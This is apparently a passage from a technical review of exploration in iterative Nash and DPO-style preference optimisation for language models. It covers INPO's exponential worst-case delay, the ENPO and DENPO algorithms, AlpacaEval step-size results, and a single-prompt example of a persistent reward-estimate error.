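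A different judge can also reverse the order of the methods. On Llama, the bonus with the highest win rate from the training judge, 75.0 per cent, scored 24.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as the judge, below plain DPO's 25.7. Another bonus, with a win rate of 74.3 per cent, had the best AlpacaEval 2 score, 28.3. More efficient exploration helps a policy find responses that its training judge rates highly sooner, including some that other judges rate poorly.

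### Exploration in a preference game

Under general preferences, the learner looks for an equilibrium policy instead of maximising a reward. A common practical method, INPO, moves towards the equilibrium in steps. If s is the step size, each update aims at

π_next(a) ∝ π(a)^(1 − s/η) · π₀(a)^(s/η) · exp(s · P(a beats π)),

where P(a beats π) is the chance that people prefer a to a response from the current policy. The update starts from the current policy and pulls it part of the way back to π₀. When it no longer changes anything, π has the Gibbs form of the equilibrium.

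Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that INPO can get stuck for a time exponential in η. There is a problem on which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner stays a constant distance from the equilibrium through round T as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · exp(η/4),

where n is the number of samples per round. The inequality has the form one would expect if the learner had to draw a response with a probability of about exp(−η/4) before it could improve. With n = 1 and δ = ½, the delay is at least 17 rounds at η = 20, about 33,500 at η = 50 and 9 billion at η = 100.

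Nan and colleagues begin their discussion with the claim that deliberate exploration is necessary. The proposition, like the earlier result for online DPO, supports this claim only for guarantees that must hold for every problem. It is compatible with the logarithmic bounds for greedy sampling, which have larger exponential factors.

Their own algorithm, ENPO, avoids the exponential factor with a second policy, the explorer. Each round works as follows:

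1. The learner draws pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimates from fresh comparisons how often each response beats the current policy.
2. It fits the next policy to the update above. An extra term rewards the policy for keeping its own recent responses likely, which prevents large jumps.
3. It chooses a new explorer whose responses would best separate the fitted policy from the alternatives that past pairs have not ruled out.

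The regret bound grows with √T and, for large η, roughly with η² instead of exponentially. But T counts rounds, and round t uses about t³ comparisons, so a run of 100 rounds needs about 26 million comparisons. Reducing the average shortfall to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds and therefore about 1/ε⁸ comparisons. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to reduce the batch size. A second algorithm achieves logarithmic regret without the exponential factor by comparing each response with its most uncertain rival, much as Wang and colleagues do, but it has to solve the whole preference game in every round.

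### Larger steps or better exploration

For language models, Nan and colleagues propose DENPO, which replaces ENPO's search for an explorer with an approximation that takes less compute. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations of 20,000 prompts each, with the Skywork reward model as the judge. They ran every method three times, which makes this the best-documented comparison of its kind here. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, for step sizes relative to the default. The ± values are standard deviations across runs.

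| Step size | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 1.3 |
| 2 | 52.1 ± 2.6 | 52.6 ± 3.1 |
| 4 | 46.3 ± 2.9 | 57.6 ± 2.9 |
| 8 | 30.2 ± 2.4 | 58.3 ± 1.0 |

The initial model scored 34.8 and XPO 47.1. At the default step size, DENPO scored slightly below INPO on this benchmark and on the group's other three. DENPO outperformed INPO only at larger step sizes, where INPO's performance collapsed.

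The gain seems to come more from stability than from exploration. DENPO has both an explorer and a stabilising term that prevents large jumps, and the table does not separate their effects. The default step size is about 133, so if one response beats the current policy 10 percentage points more often than another does, a single exact update multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 600,000. It is not surprising that a method without the stabilising term ends up below its starting point at eight times that step size. The natural control would be INPO with the stabilising term but no explorer.

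With each method at its best step size, DENPO leads by 4.6 points in the table above, a large gap compared with the variation between runs. It also leads by 2.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval 2 judge and by 4.3 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. These two gaps are only about 2.3 and 2.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence with three runs per method. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, the difference is 0.05 on a ten-point scale.

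In these comparisons, the methods use the same number of prompts and iterations but not the same amount of compute. INPO draws eight responses per prompt and keeps the 70 per cent of pairs with the clearest reward difference. DENPO draws two responses to train on and four more to estimate win rates, uses every prompt, and trains an adversary alongside the policy. In a separate comparison, Nan and colleagues report that DENPO also leads when compute is matched.

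### Passive learners at very large η

The experiments use far weaker regularisation than any setting in which the bounds for greedy sampling are informative. In the game, preferences lie between 0 and 1, so the published penalty weight of 0.0025 gives η = 400. DEPO's main setting uses a weight of 0.03. Its scores for the same prompt must sometimes differ by 6 points, and with a 6-point range, rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 gives η = 200.

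At η = 400, the worst-case delay for INPO would exceed 10³⁰ rounds even with 20,000 samples per round. Yet INPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.8 to 53.7 in three iterations. Iterative DPO also improved in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, from 62.4 per cent of held-out comparisons after the first round to 66.6 after the second and 72.5 after the third. The passive learners may have missed something, but they did not get stuck in the way the lower bounds describe.

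One reason may be that the initial models already produce good responses to ordinary requests. Another may be that training stops long before the policy reaches the Gibbs policy for such a large η. Nan and colleagues make one pass over the data per stage with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so the trained policy keeps much more variety than the formula allows. Changing η without changing the amount of training may then have little effect. Zhang and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 for DEPO, and its final win rate on AlpacaEval prompts stayed between 92.1 and 92.8 per cent. They did not repeat the experiment for DPO without a bonus, so they did not test whether weaker regularisation hurts a greedy learner more.

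Three rounds also leave little time for lock-in to develop. The initial model writes the first batch, so a fitted policy influences only the remaining two. By then the learner has thousands of comparisons from a varied policy, so a few unlucky early results are unimportant. Asghari and colleagues updated their policy about 3,000 times over 200,000 comparisons, which gave lock-in much more time to develop. Their online learner without uncertainty-guided selection still did much better than offline RLHF.

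None of these scores measures regret, because a win rate after the last round ignores both the KL penalty and the quality of responses in earlier rounds. Win rates against a weak opponent also compress the differences between methods. If the reward gap were the same on every prompt, win rates against the initial model of 92.8 per cent for DEPO and 91.2 per cent for DPO would mean that DEPO beats DPO in about 55 per cent of direct comparisons.

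### One prompt on which the error persisted

The closest these experiments come to showing lock-in is on a single prompt in the 2024 paper. Dwaracherla and colleagues followed the reward estimates for two responses to it, the one double Thompson sampling finally chose and the one Boltzmann exploration chose. The judge prefers the first response 57.5 per cent of the time. After 40,000 comparisons, the Boltzmann learner still predicted that the second would win more often.

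The other learner made the same mistake for part of the run, but its margin of error always included the possibility that the first response was better, and its estimate eventually recovered. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration guided by uncertainty. The networks in the ensemble were the same size as the Boltzmann learner's single network, so the persistent error probably didn't arise because the network was too small to represent the right answer.

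That is suggestive, but the prompt was in the test set, so neither learner received a comparison on it, and the wrong estimate must have come from comparisons on other prompts. Lock-in would mean that the Boltzmann learner had stopped collecting the kind of comparison that would have corrected the estimate, and the example doesn't show how often it collected them. The judge's preference was also slight, equivalent to a reward difference of 0.3. With 2,048 test prompts to choose from, we would expect to find some where one learner is slightly wrong and the other slightly right.

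A direct test would start from a reward model that underrates one kind of answer, such as those that admit uncertainty. The experimenter would record how often the policy produces these answers and how quickly their scores recover, at several values of η. A second run would add a fixed number of comparisons between the underrated answers and the usual ones. If the error persisted in the first run but soon disappeared in the second, missing comparisons would be the cause. If it persisted in both, the cause would be the reward model, the judge or the training procedure, and an exploration bonus would not fix it.
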